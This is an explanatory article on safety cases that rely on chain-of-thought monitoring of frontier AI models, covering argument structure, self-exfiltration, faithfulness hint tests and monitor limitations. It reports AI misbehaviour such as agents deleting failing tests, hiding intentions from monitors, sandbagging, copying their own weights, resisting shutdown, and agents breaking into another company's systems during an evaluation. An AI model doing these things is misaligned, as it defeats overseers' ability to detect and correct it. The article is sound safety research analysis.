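# Safety cases built on chain-of-thought evidence: what the argument must establish and how its assumptions are tested

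## What is a safety case, and why would one use a model's chain of thought?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been working out what a safety case would look like for a frontier AI system, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capabilities. Some of them want to base part of the argument on the model's chain of thought (CoT), the text that many recent models write before they answer a question or take an action. This appeals to them because, if a model must work through a harmful plan in writing, a reader can find the plan before the model carries it out. Researchers can test whether the model does need to write the plan out and whether a reader would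 find it.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case makes a single main claim, and the rest of the document supports it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim the objective and sketches a safety case for an imaginary model. In the sketch, the objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, where an unacceptable risk is a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

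The next part is the context, or scope, which covers what the model is, how its developer trained it, who can use it and which safeguards are running. Anyone with a free account can use the imaginary model, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and passes suspected violations to staff. The scope also has an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

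The argument in a safety case breaks its main claim into a hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest that a developer begin by replacing the abstract claim that its systems "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's server. They draw the hierarchy as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, a format that safety engineers already use. The evidence is at the bottom of the chart: test results, expert consultations, forecasts, and reports from red teams, who attack the system to find its weak points.

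Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of proof. The top claim must also be about outcomes. A company that ran every recommended test has shown that it followed a procedure, but it still has to explain why passing those tests means the risk is low.

The UK first introduced safety cases formally in 1965, for its nuclear industry (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that these rules did not make companies examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively, and safety cases spread as the alternative. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there are few empirical studies of their effectiveness.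 They also report that some critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and review.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and follows the system until it is decommissioned, while most AI safety cases address whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that a clean record in test flights is only one part of the case. They think that before building a new kind of model, managers should weigh harms such as reasoning that performs better but that people can no longer follow.

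### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they illustrate by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

The *inability* argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. To support it, a red team lists the ways someone could use the model to do harm, or the model could do harm by itself. The team then designs safe stand-in tasks, such as basic questions about bioweapon development, and shows that the model fails them even after extra training meant to make it succeed.

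In a *control* argument, the developer grants that the model is able to cause harm and relies on the restrictions around it. For example, a model might know how to help with a bioweapon, while a monitoring system blocks any output that would do so. The developer assumes that some models and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm, and a red team tries to show what that strategy would achieve.

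In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the model could do harm but will not, for example because it followed the developer's rules in a very wide range of tests. The weak point is the assumption that the model will behave the same way after release. Users may try harder than the testers did to make it misbehave, and rare inputs that no tester thought of may turn up.

The head of the security firm might instead say that the diamond is safe. The equivalent for AI is *deference*, in which a company asks an AI adviser whose reliability it has already established whether a new model is dangerous, and accepts the answer.

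Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move along this sequence as models improve. They rate inability arguments as strong evidence but poorly suited to more powerful systems, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities that developers would need to show it lacks.

Reading a model's reasoning can support more than one of these arguments. Clymer and colleagues call this "externalized reasoning" and list it as a form of both control and trustworthiness. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes what each would involve. For a control case, the developer reads the chain of thought while the model is in use and stops the model when it starts to reason towards something dangerous. For a trustworthiness case, testers read it before release to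 look for signs of bad intentions, and treat finding none as evidence that the model is trustworthy. People can do much of the reading during testing, but wide deployment produces too much text for them, so other AI systems have to do most of it.

### Where the chain of thought comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token with a fixed sequence of calculations, called a "forward pass", and can do only a limited amount of work in one pass. But everything it has written becomes input to the next pass, so it can write down intermediate results and use them later. Asked for 47 × 86, a model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two. If it went straight to 4,042, it would have to do all the work internally.

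Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. As Schulz describes the method, developers first train the model to write a chain of thought before its answer. The model then attempts problems with checkable answers, such as math or programming problems. A grader scores the final answer, and the training algorithm makes all the tokens in successful attempts more probable, including the reasoning. The model learns to write out steps because attempts with useful steps more often end in a right answer.

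In this basic form of the method, the reward depends only on the answer. Training doesn't reward the model for reasoning that looks innocent, which is a good reason to read the chain of thought. It also doesn't reward clear or complete reasoning, so a monitor relies on a property that the developer never trained for. Schulz says that, from the standpoint of capability, the chain of thought is "essentially an artifact" of training that happens to be very useful for safety.

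People use the phrase "the model's reasoning" for several different texts. The raw chain of thought consists of the original tokens, including false starts, guesses and asides. A provider may withhold this text and show users a summary, usually written by another model. The summary played no part in producing the answer and can omit an important line. The answer itself often contains an explanation, which the model writes for the user and which may look nothing like how it reached the answer. An argument about what the model had to write down in order to act concerns the raw text, so an outside reviewer who sees only summaries cannot check it.

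A monitor, which is usually another AI model but can be a person, reads a model's raw reasoning text, its actions or both, and flags suspected misbehaviour. Two terms describe how far the monitor can rely on what it reads.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the output. If a model reaches an answer for one reason but writes down a different reason, its chain of thought is unfaithful, even if the written reason sounds sensible.

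*Monitorability* is how well a given monitor can detect a given behaviour from the reasoning and actions it has access to. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent writes a page about code style that has no influence on what it does, then a line saying that it will delete the failing test, and then it deletes the test. Most of that text does not explain the agent's behavior, but a monitor can detect the cheating from the one line about the test. Schulz makes the same point about safety cases in general, arguing that irrelevant reasoning does not weaken the safety case as long as the model cannot reason about the dangerous capability without the monitor catching it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a contrasting case,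 in which a model intends to cheat but leaves the intention out of its chain of thought, and counts that model as less monitorable than one that writes the intention down.

### Why interest has grown

Developers have so far relied mostly on the argument that their models are unable to cause serious harm. In October 2025, Schulz already saw that argument weakening. Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because its abilities related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons were growing, and OpenAI had added monitors to GPT-5 that could withhold dangerous biological and chemical information. A few months before Schulz wrote, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, had recommended that companies invest in reading chains of thought alongside their existing safety methods. It also warned that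 the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their own decisions affect it.

In 2026 the inability argument no longer held in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, has two capability thresholds (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during its development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

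A model meets the bar for the designation if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of that material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate tests under expert direction, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

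After results like these, OpenAI cannot argue that Astra is unable to do serious harm through computers, so its case has to rest on the other types of argument. To prevent misuse, OpenAI relies on trained refusals, classifiers that detect abuse, and limits on who can use the most advanced functions. To prevent harmful actions by the model itself, it relies first on a trustworthiness claim, that Astra has been trained to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. It then uses the chain of thought as a control measure, with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI states that this monitoring cannot replace good alignment, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

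The matter also became urgent because of an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore address the stage that Feakins and colleagues accused AI researchers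 of neglecting, but not deployment, on which those researchers had concentrated. By 18 November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed shared industry limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a limit. The proposed criteria for the first limit centre on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities increase.

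## What does the argument look like, step by step?

Schulz builds the safety case in two parts. The developer shows that the model cannot cause a given harm without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect any reasoning in the chain of thought that would make the harm possible. Spelled out, with a final step that the two parts take for granted, the argument runs as follows:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model cannot cause the harm.
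2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work towards the harm, the reasoning that makes the harm possible appears there in a form that a monitor can understand.
3. The monitor reads that reasoning and flags it.
4. After a flag, the developer or an automatic system stops the model before the harm happens.

Conclusion: the model will not cause the harm in this setting.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt at least one of them. If the model had caused the harm, premise 1 implies that it used its chain of thought, premise 2 that the reasoning was visible there, premise 3 that the monitor flagged it, and premise 4 that something stopped the model in time. But then the model did not cause the harm, which is a contradiction.

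Researchers test premise 1 by measuring what a model can do when it can't write intermediate reasoning. How much premise 2 demands depends on whether the text has to be faithful. Researchers also need to know whether a model could produce unreadable or deliberately misleading text, and whether training has rewarded it for innocent-looking reasoning. They test premise 3 by measuring how often monitors catch misbehaviour. Premise 4 depends more on the developer's systems and staff than on the model.

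### An example: a model that copies itself

Schulz applies the argument to self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights off its developer's servers. The main claim is that the model will not do this while deployed, and two other claims support it.

One claim in the argument is that the model cannot exfiltrate itself without its chain of thought. To support this, the developer runs the same dangerous-capability tests it would use for an ordinary inability argument, but blocks written reasoning and tries to get the best performance the model can reach without it. The developer may already know that the model can pass these tests when it reasons in writing. In that case, an inability argument fails for the full model but can still work for the model without written reasoning.

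The other claim is that the monitor flags any attempt to reason about exfiltration. The developer needs evidence that the model cannot encode its reasoning in a way the monitor misses. Researchers can test this by giving the model more and more help with hiding its reasoning and checking whether the monitor still catches it. The developer also needs evidence that the monitor can and will flag reasoning in plain language, since a monitor that is itself an AI model might recognise a plan and not report it. Schulz does not develop this last part, but refers to existing methods for building control safety cases.

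Even if all the evidence is favorable, the developer has dealt with only one dangerous action. Schulz says that a complete safety case must cover every relevant catastrophic risk, and that any route to catastrophe without monitorable reasoning needs a separate safety case that does not rely on the chain of thought. For example, an agent with permission to delete a hospital's records could do so with a single command, so the developer should not expect it to write out a plan first. Removing the permission or keeping backups would be a better safeguard than monitoring the agent's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that actions of this kind may become more common as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. So the developer also needs a list of the routes to harm and a reason to believe that the list is complete.

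### Why a model would write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect dangerous reasoning to appear in the text. It calls them the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

Models need to write out long reasoning because they can compute only so much in one forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier language models, information moves up through a stack of layers, and a result from a high layer can get back to a lower one only if the model writes it down as a token. A long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before, must therefore pass through the text at some point. The paper compares the chain of thought to working memory. It says the most severe risks, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, probably require reasoning of this length, but it calls this an open question.

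From this they derive the "externalized reasoning property", which claims that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks and that humans can understand the text by default. The design of the transformer supports only the first claim, since a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. The reason to expect readable text is that models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. Shah and Farquhar (2026) make the same distinction in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a report on their safety team at Google DeepMind. They write that if a model needs the chain of thought to do a task, the relevant information must be in it, but this doesn't show that anyone can understand it.

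The propensity is a model's habit of writing out its reasoning when it could manage without doing so. Models often write down even reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, such as "Let's hack", which lets a monitor catch it. But the habit does not support premise 1, because a model that merely tends to write its plans down could also act without doing so. The habit may also fade, for example if a developer penalises long chains of thought or if the model learns that someone is reading them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to necessity and how much to habit, so a monitor's good record does not prove that the model needed to write out its reasoning.

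In a talk later in 2025, Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's two lead authors, gave a different second ground. According to the summary of Korbak (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. An inability to hide information would be much better evidence than a habit of not hiding it, but that inability can change from one model to the next. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at controlling its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol.

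### Needing to write, and needing to write about the harm

Premise 2, that the text contains what matters, does not follow from premise 1, that the model needs the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may need its chain of thought to complete a task without needing to write about the part of the task that the monitor is looking for.

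They separate four levels of necessity, which they illustrate with a medical diagnosis and a monitor that tries to tell which facts about the patient influenced it:

- At level 0, the model may be able to reach the diagnosis without any chain of thought, so the text may be a justification written afterwards.
- At level 1, the model needs the chain of thought to reach the diagnosis, but might still take the patient's age into account separately, in a single forward pass.
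- At level 2, the model also needs the chain of thought to take age into account, although age may only tilt the reasoning slightly at many points.
- At level 3, the model must spend some minimum number of consecutive forward passes mainly on the patient's age.

To test levels 1 and 2, Bürger and colleagues gave thyroid patients' records to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each record had up to 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory values, and the model had to choose among 10 diagnoses. For level 1, the researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. In these cases the model could not have been justifying an answer it already had.

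They then removed one attribute from the record and compared the model's accuracy with and without it. If accuracy is *p* with the attribute and *q* without it, the attribute must have influenced at least (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the right answers the model gave with it. For example, if removing the patient's sex lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, sex influenced at least a fifth of those answers. A monitorable chain of thought should use the patient's sex as a reason in at least a fifth of them.

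The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an attribute recorded as "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never gave either as a reason. To test whether the attributes affected the answer separately from the reasoning, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and only then added the attribute to the record. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, even though someone reading that reasoning would have missed it.

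The experiments used harmless tasks and small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and a slightly skewed diagnosis is very different from a plan to escape from a server. Bürger and colleagues expect the chain of thought to become monitorable at level 3 if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. They think an earlier Google DeepMind experiment, in which monitoring worked almost perfectly, very likely tested that level.

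Self-exfiltration would presumably take long stretches of reasoning about exfiltration, but subtle sabotage might take very little reasoning about sabotage. A model could need its chain of thought to write a large program, but need only a slight bias in that reasoning to leave a weakness in one line. For harms like that, the developer has to show that the model needs sustained reasoning about the harmful part, not just that it fails the task without a chain of thought.

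### Other versions of the argument

Google DeepMind's researchers divide the argument into three properties. *Necessity* means that a model must plan in its chain of thought to reach a difficult, undesired goal without being caught. *Monitorability* here means that when the chain of thought is necessary, a reader can tell from it whether the model is taking bad actions. *Automatability* means that developers can build automated monitors that do this at scale about as well as human auditors.

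DeepMind's necessity claim is easier to satisfy than Schulz's because it includes the words "without being caught". Suppose a model could make a clumsy attempt to copy itself without any planning. If the attempt could succeed, Schulz's premise 1 would be false. DeepMind's claim would still hold as long as ordinary security measures detected the attempt, so it relies on oversight unrelated to the chain of thought. The condition about being caught also explains why the DeepMind team tests models for stealth. Shah and Farquhar say these tests assess what a model could do if nobody monitored it, and whether it could evade a monitor when the task requires difficult reasoning.

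Schulz considers what happens when either people or trusted AI systems, but not both, can understand a model's reasoning. If only people can understand it, the developer has no way to monitor a widely used model. If only the AI systems can, the developer has to rely on their judgment that the reasoning is harmless, which turns the control argument into a deference argument.

Davies and Bearman describe a chain of five conditions. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning. It must be in readable human language. It must be faithful. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour. Finally, the monitor must do better with the chain of thought than it would by watching actions alone. Their purpose is to decide what developers should publish about their models, so they pair each condition with something a developer could disclose:

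- for existence and necessity, access to the raw text and details of the model's architecture for qualified outsiders;
- for readability, a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a human can follow the text;
- for faithfulness, the results of several tests, because no single test detects every kind of failure;
- for detection, the share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses;
- for added value, the monitor's performance with actions only, with the chain of thought only, and with everything.

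The conditions are in order, so if several of these measurements get worse together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Every failure Davies and Bearman found in the research literature breaks at least one condition, though they do not claim the list is exhaustive.

The condition on existence makes explicit Schulz's background assumption that there will be reasoning text to monitor. A future system might reason in internal states and leave no text. Schulz says monitoring can survive only if future systems still process and generate language, spread their computation over more than one forward pass, and leave behind something that people can read as language or translate into it.

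Unlike the other conditions, the condition on added value can fail while the model remains safe. If monitors that see only actions improve until they catch everything, the chain of thought adds nothing, and the developer can leave it out of the safety case. If the chain of thought stops adding value because it has become less informative, the developer has lost evidence. In either case, Davies and Bearman would want people to know, and to reconsider how much effort to spend on preserving the chain of thought.

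| | Schulz | Google DeepMind | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Davies and Bearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm require written reasoning? | Yes, shown separately for each harm | Yes, if the model is to avoid being caught | Yes for sufficiently hard tasks; habit helps with others | Yes, for complex reasoning in general |
| Must the text be readable? | Yes, by the monitor | Yes | Yes, and it is by default | Yes, by humans |
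| Must the text be faithful? | Not completely | Not completely | Not completely | Yes |
| Must a monitor catch the harm? | Yes | Yes, automatically and at scale | Yes, but how well is an open question | Yes |
| Must the text add to what actions show? | Not a premise | Not a premise | Not a premise, but a reported benefit | Yes |
| What does it leave out? | Detailed evidence about the monitor | Harms that need no difficult plan | How much monitorability is enough | Whether the monitor sees all relevant activity |

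All four versions hold only if dangerous work needs written reasoning and someone can read it. They differ explicitly on faithfulness. Davies and Bearman set aside the question of whether a monitor covers all the relevant activity. This omission mattered in their own leading example, the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. The agents' reasoning could have met all five conditions without preventing the break-in. This is a failure of premise 3 in the numbered argument, because the monitor has to read the reasoning before it can flag anything.

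### Three uses of the evidence

Developers and researchers read chains of thought for purposes such as understanding a model's decisions, mitigating misuse and misalignment, and debugging (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*). A safety case needs different premises depending on whether the developer uses this evidence to stop harm while the model is running, to search for bad tendencies before release, or to explain an incident afterwards.

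To stop harm at run time, the developer needs all four. If the harm takes sustained reasoning, and the monitor would detect that reasoning, then a clean chain of thought means that the model is not carrying out the harm now. The developer doesn't have to know the model's goals or predict what it will do next week, because the monitor will still be checking its chain of thought then.

The premises are hard to establish because they must hold everywhere the model is used. Schulz argues that a widely deployed model will probably come across detailed descriptions of how to encode its reasoning, including in research papers. The developer should therefore assume that the model can use any method of evasion that a prompt could teach it. Whether a monitor is good enough also depends on more than its accuracy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor with many false alarms can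 still be useful if the developer can easily discard a suspicious action and have the model try again.

A search before release is easier to run because testers choose what the model sees. They can keep descriptions of evasion methods away from it or give the monitor the same information. But a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence here than in either of the other uses, because the developer wants to draw a conclusion about situations the tests did not include.

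Suppose a model would sabotage its developer's research if it ever had control of a large training run. In a test where it has no such control, it has no sabotage to plan. The necessity argument gives no reason to expect anything suspicious in the text, because it applies only to carrying out hard tasks, and a model can have a disposition without writing about it. Acting on a disposition may also take very little reasoning. A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, may only have to give wrong answers. Bürger and colleagues point out that such answers are not dangerous in themselves, and that the developer should worry about the reason for them. The failures in their own experiments were of the same type, in that the text omitted a factor that had influenced the answer.

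An incriminating chain of thought is much stronger evidence than a clean one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that when models pretend to have goals that people would approve of, their reasoning often reveals the pretence, even if they have not yet done anything wrong. If testers find no such passage, they learn only that the model did not write one in those tests, and the paper warns that this could create a false sense of safety. Schulz's trustworthiness case relies on the absence of such passages. Unlike the control case, it therefore needs the premise that if the model had a bad tendency, the tests would have made it show in the chain of thought.

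After an incident, investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly which text to read. They do not need to show that the model had to write its reasoning down, since whatever it did write may help them. They can also work slowly and without an automated monitor. However, someone must have kept the raw text, and it must reflect the real cause of the behaviour. A monitor that detects a model preparing to disable its own shutdown mechanism should stop it whatever the motive, but an investigator has to know the motive to fix the right problem. Shah and Farquhar describe a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself until their team traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

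Investigators also have to understand what they read. Davies and Bearman observe that OpenAI's report on misaligned activity by its agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would find the original hard to follow. Readers who cannot follow the original have to trust OpenAI's interpretations.

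## Does the chain of thought have to be faithful?

Davies and Bearman require a faithful chain of thought, while Schulz does not. The disagreement matters because researchers have repeatedly found that models' chains of thought omit factors that changed their answers. If a safety case needed complete faithfulness, those findings would be enough to invalidate it.

### Hint tests

The usual way to catch an unfaithful chain of thought is a hint test. A tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The tester can't directly observe why the model chose its answer, but does know one thing a complete explanation would include.

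*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this design. One version reordered the answer options in the prompt so that the right choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it, and when it pointed to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

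In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues) extended the test to two reasoning models. The researchers inserted six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, a broad set of academic exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

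Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tests whether these figures hold for other models. The study covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and uses 498 questions from the same two sets, with the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The five kinds that add text to the question changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size.

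These rates are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both studies, scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also ran a second classifier on the same cases. It searched the text for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. The overall rate with this classifier was 82.6%, and for some hints the two classifiers gave very different results.

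| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
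| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The classifiers' results differ by 43 points on the professor hint. The phrase search counts any reference to the professor's belief, whereas the Sonnet judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that mentions the professor's belief but argues for the same answer on other grounds can pass the phrase search and fail the Sonnet judge's test. A monitor that looks for undue deference might need only the mention.

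By the Sonnet judge's count, the models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones across 445 logic puzzles. An average over all hints may therefore understate how often a model reveals the influences that matter for safety.

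The result also depends on which text the tester reads. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the raw chains of thought, but in only about 28.6% of the models' answers to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a tester who read only its answers would have concluded that it never admits to using a hint.

Hint tests can also mistake faithful reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model that wavers between two options may pick the hinted one by chance, and the test would then count its silence about the hint as unfaithful. Barez and colleagues mention Zaman and Srivastava's warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Newer models also follow hints less often, which leaves testers with fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this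 the "vanishing signal problem" and quotes Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated tests of faithfulness.

### Can a reader predict what the model will do?

Mayne and colleagues propose a measure that does not require tricking the model. It is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict how the model would behave if the case were slightly different. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had already tested explanations this way and found that predictions based on them were right about 80% of the time when there were two possible answers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have done with no explanation, so Mayne and colleagues measure how much the explanation improves their predictions.

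Suppose that a model reads a description of a patient, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, along with a description of another patient who differs in one or two respects. The predictor guesses what the first model will answer for the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *a* is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *b* is its accuracy with them, the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is:

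NSG = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative value means that they made prediction less accurate. For example, GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to about 82%, a gain of about 9.5 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is about 0.35, or 35%.

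Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about driverless cars. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with an average NSG across five predictors that ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Explanations therefore carry information about how models decide, but several details of the results limit their use in a safety case.

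An explanation can help a reader without drawing on anything that only the model knows. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the replacements worked almost as well. The largest difference was for the GPT-5 family, where NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. These differences are evidence that a model has some access to its own reasons, but any competent argument for the same answer would have supplied most of the rest of the gain.

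Much of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which expected the answer to change too often. Explanations roughly halved this error. But a safety case is more concerned with the inputs on which a model's behaviour does change. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked at those inputs separately in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, and found that reading the chains of thought of three small models lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

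Mayne and colleagues' main results are about explanations that models wrote for users. They compared these with raw chains of thought only for the Qwen 3 family, and found the raw text less helpful, perhaps because it was more than five times as long. Young's comparison favored the raw text, which was far more likely to mention the hint. A user-facing explanation may summarize the main considerations well and still omit the one that a monitor is looking for.

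About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it avoids taking action when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

These tests mostly used structured records and questions with two possible answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same idea to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are closer to what a monitor has to handle. Explanations by two Qwen models, one of them very large, did not help the predictors. Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether a model that gives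 informative explanations in harmless settings would still do so if it had something to hide.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's decision without further evidence. They do not expect the text to record every internal calculation. They want a simplified but correct causal account, which names the important factors and describes how these led to the answer. They break this down into four criteria:

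- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer results from the reasoning, and not from some other cause that the reasoning merely covers for.
- *Completeness*: the text discloses every critical cause.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic. Barez and colleagues do not insist on this one, since a model may reason badly and report its bad reasoning correctly.

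Hint tests reveal failures of the first three criteria, but models also fail them without any hint. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. The 13 must have come from outside the written steps. A reader can at least spot this kind of failure, because the steps contradict each other.

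Hidden shortcuts are harder to find because the text can be coherent. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that it used ordinary addition alongside something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It gave this explanation after answering, so this isn't strictly a failure of the chain of thought, but it shows that a model can describe a textbook method it did not fully follow.

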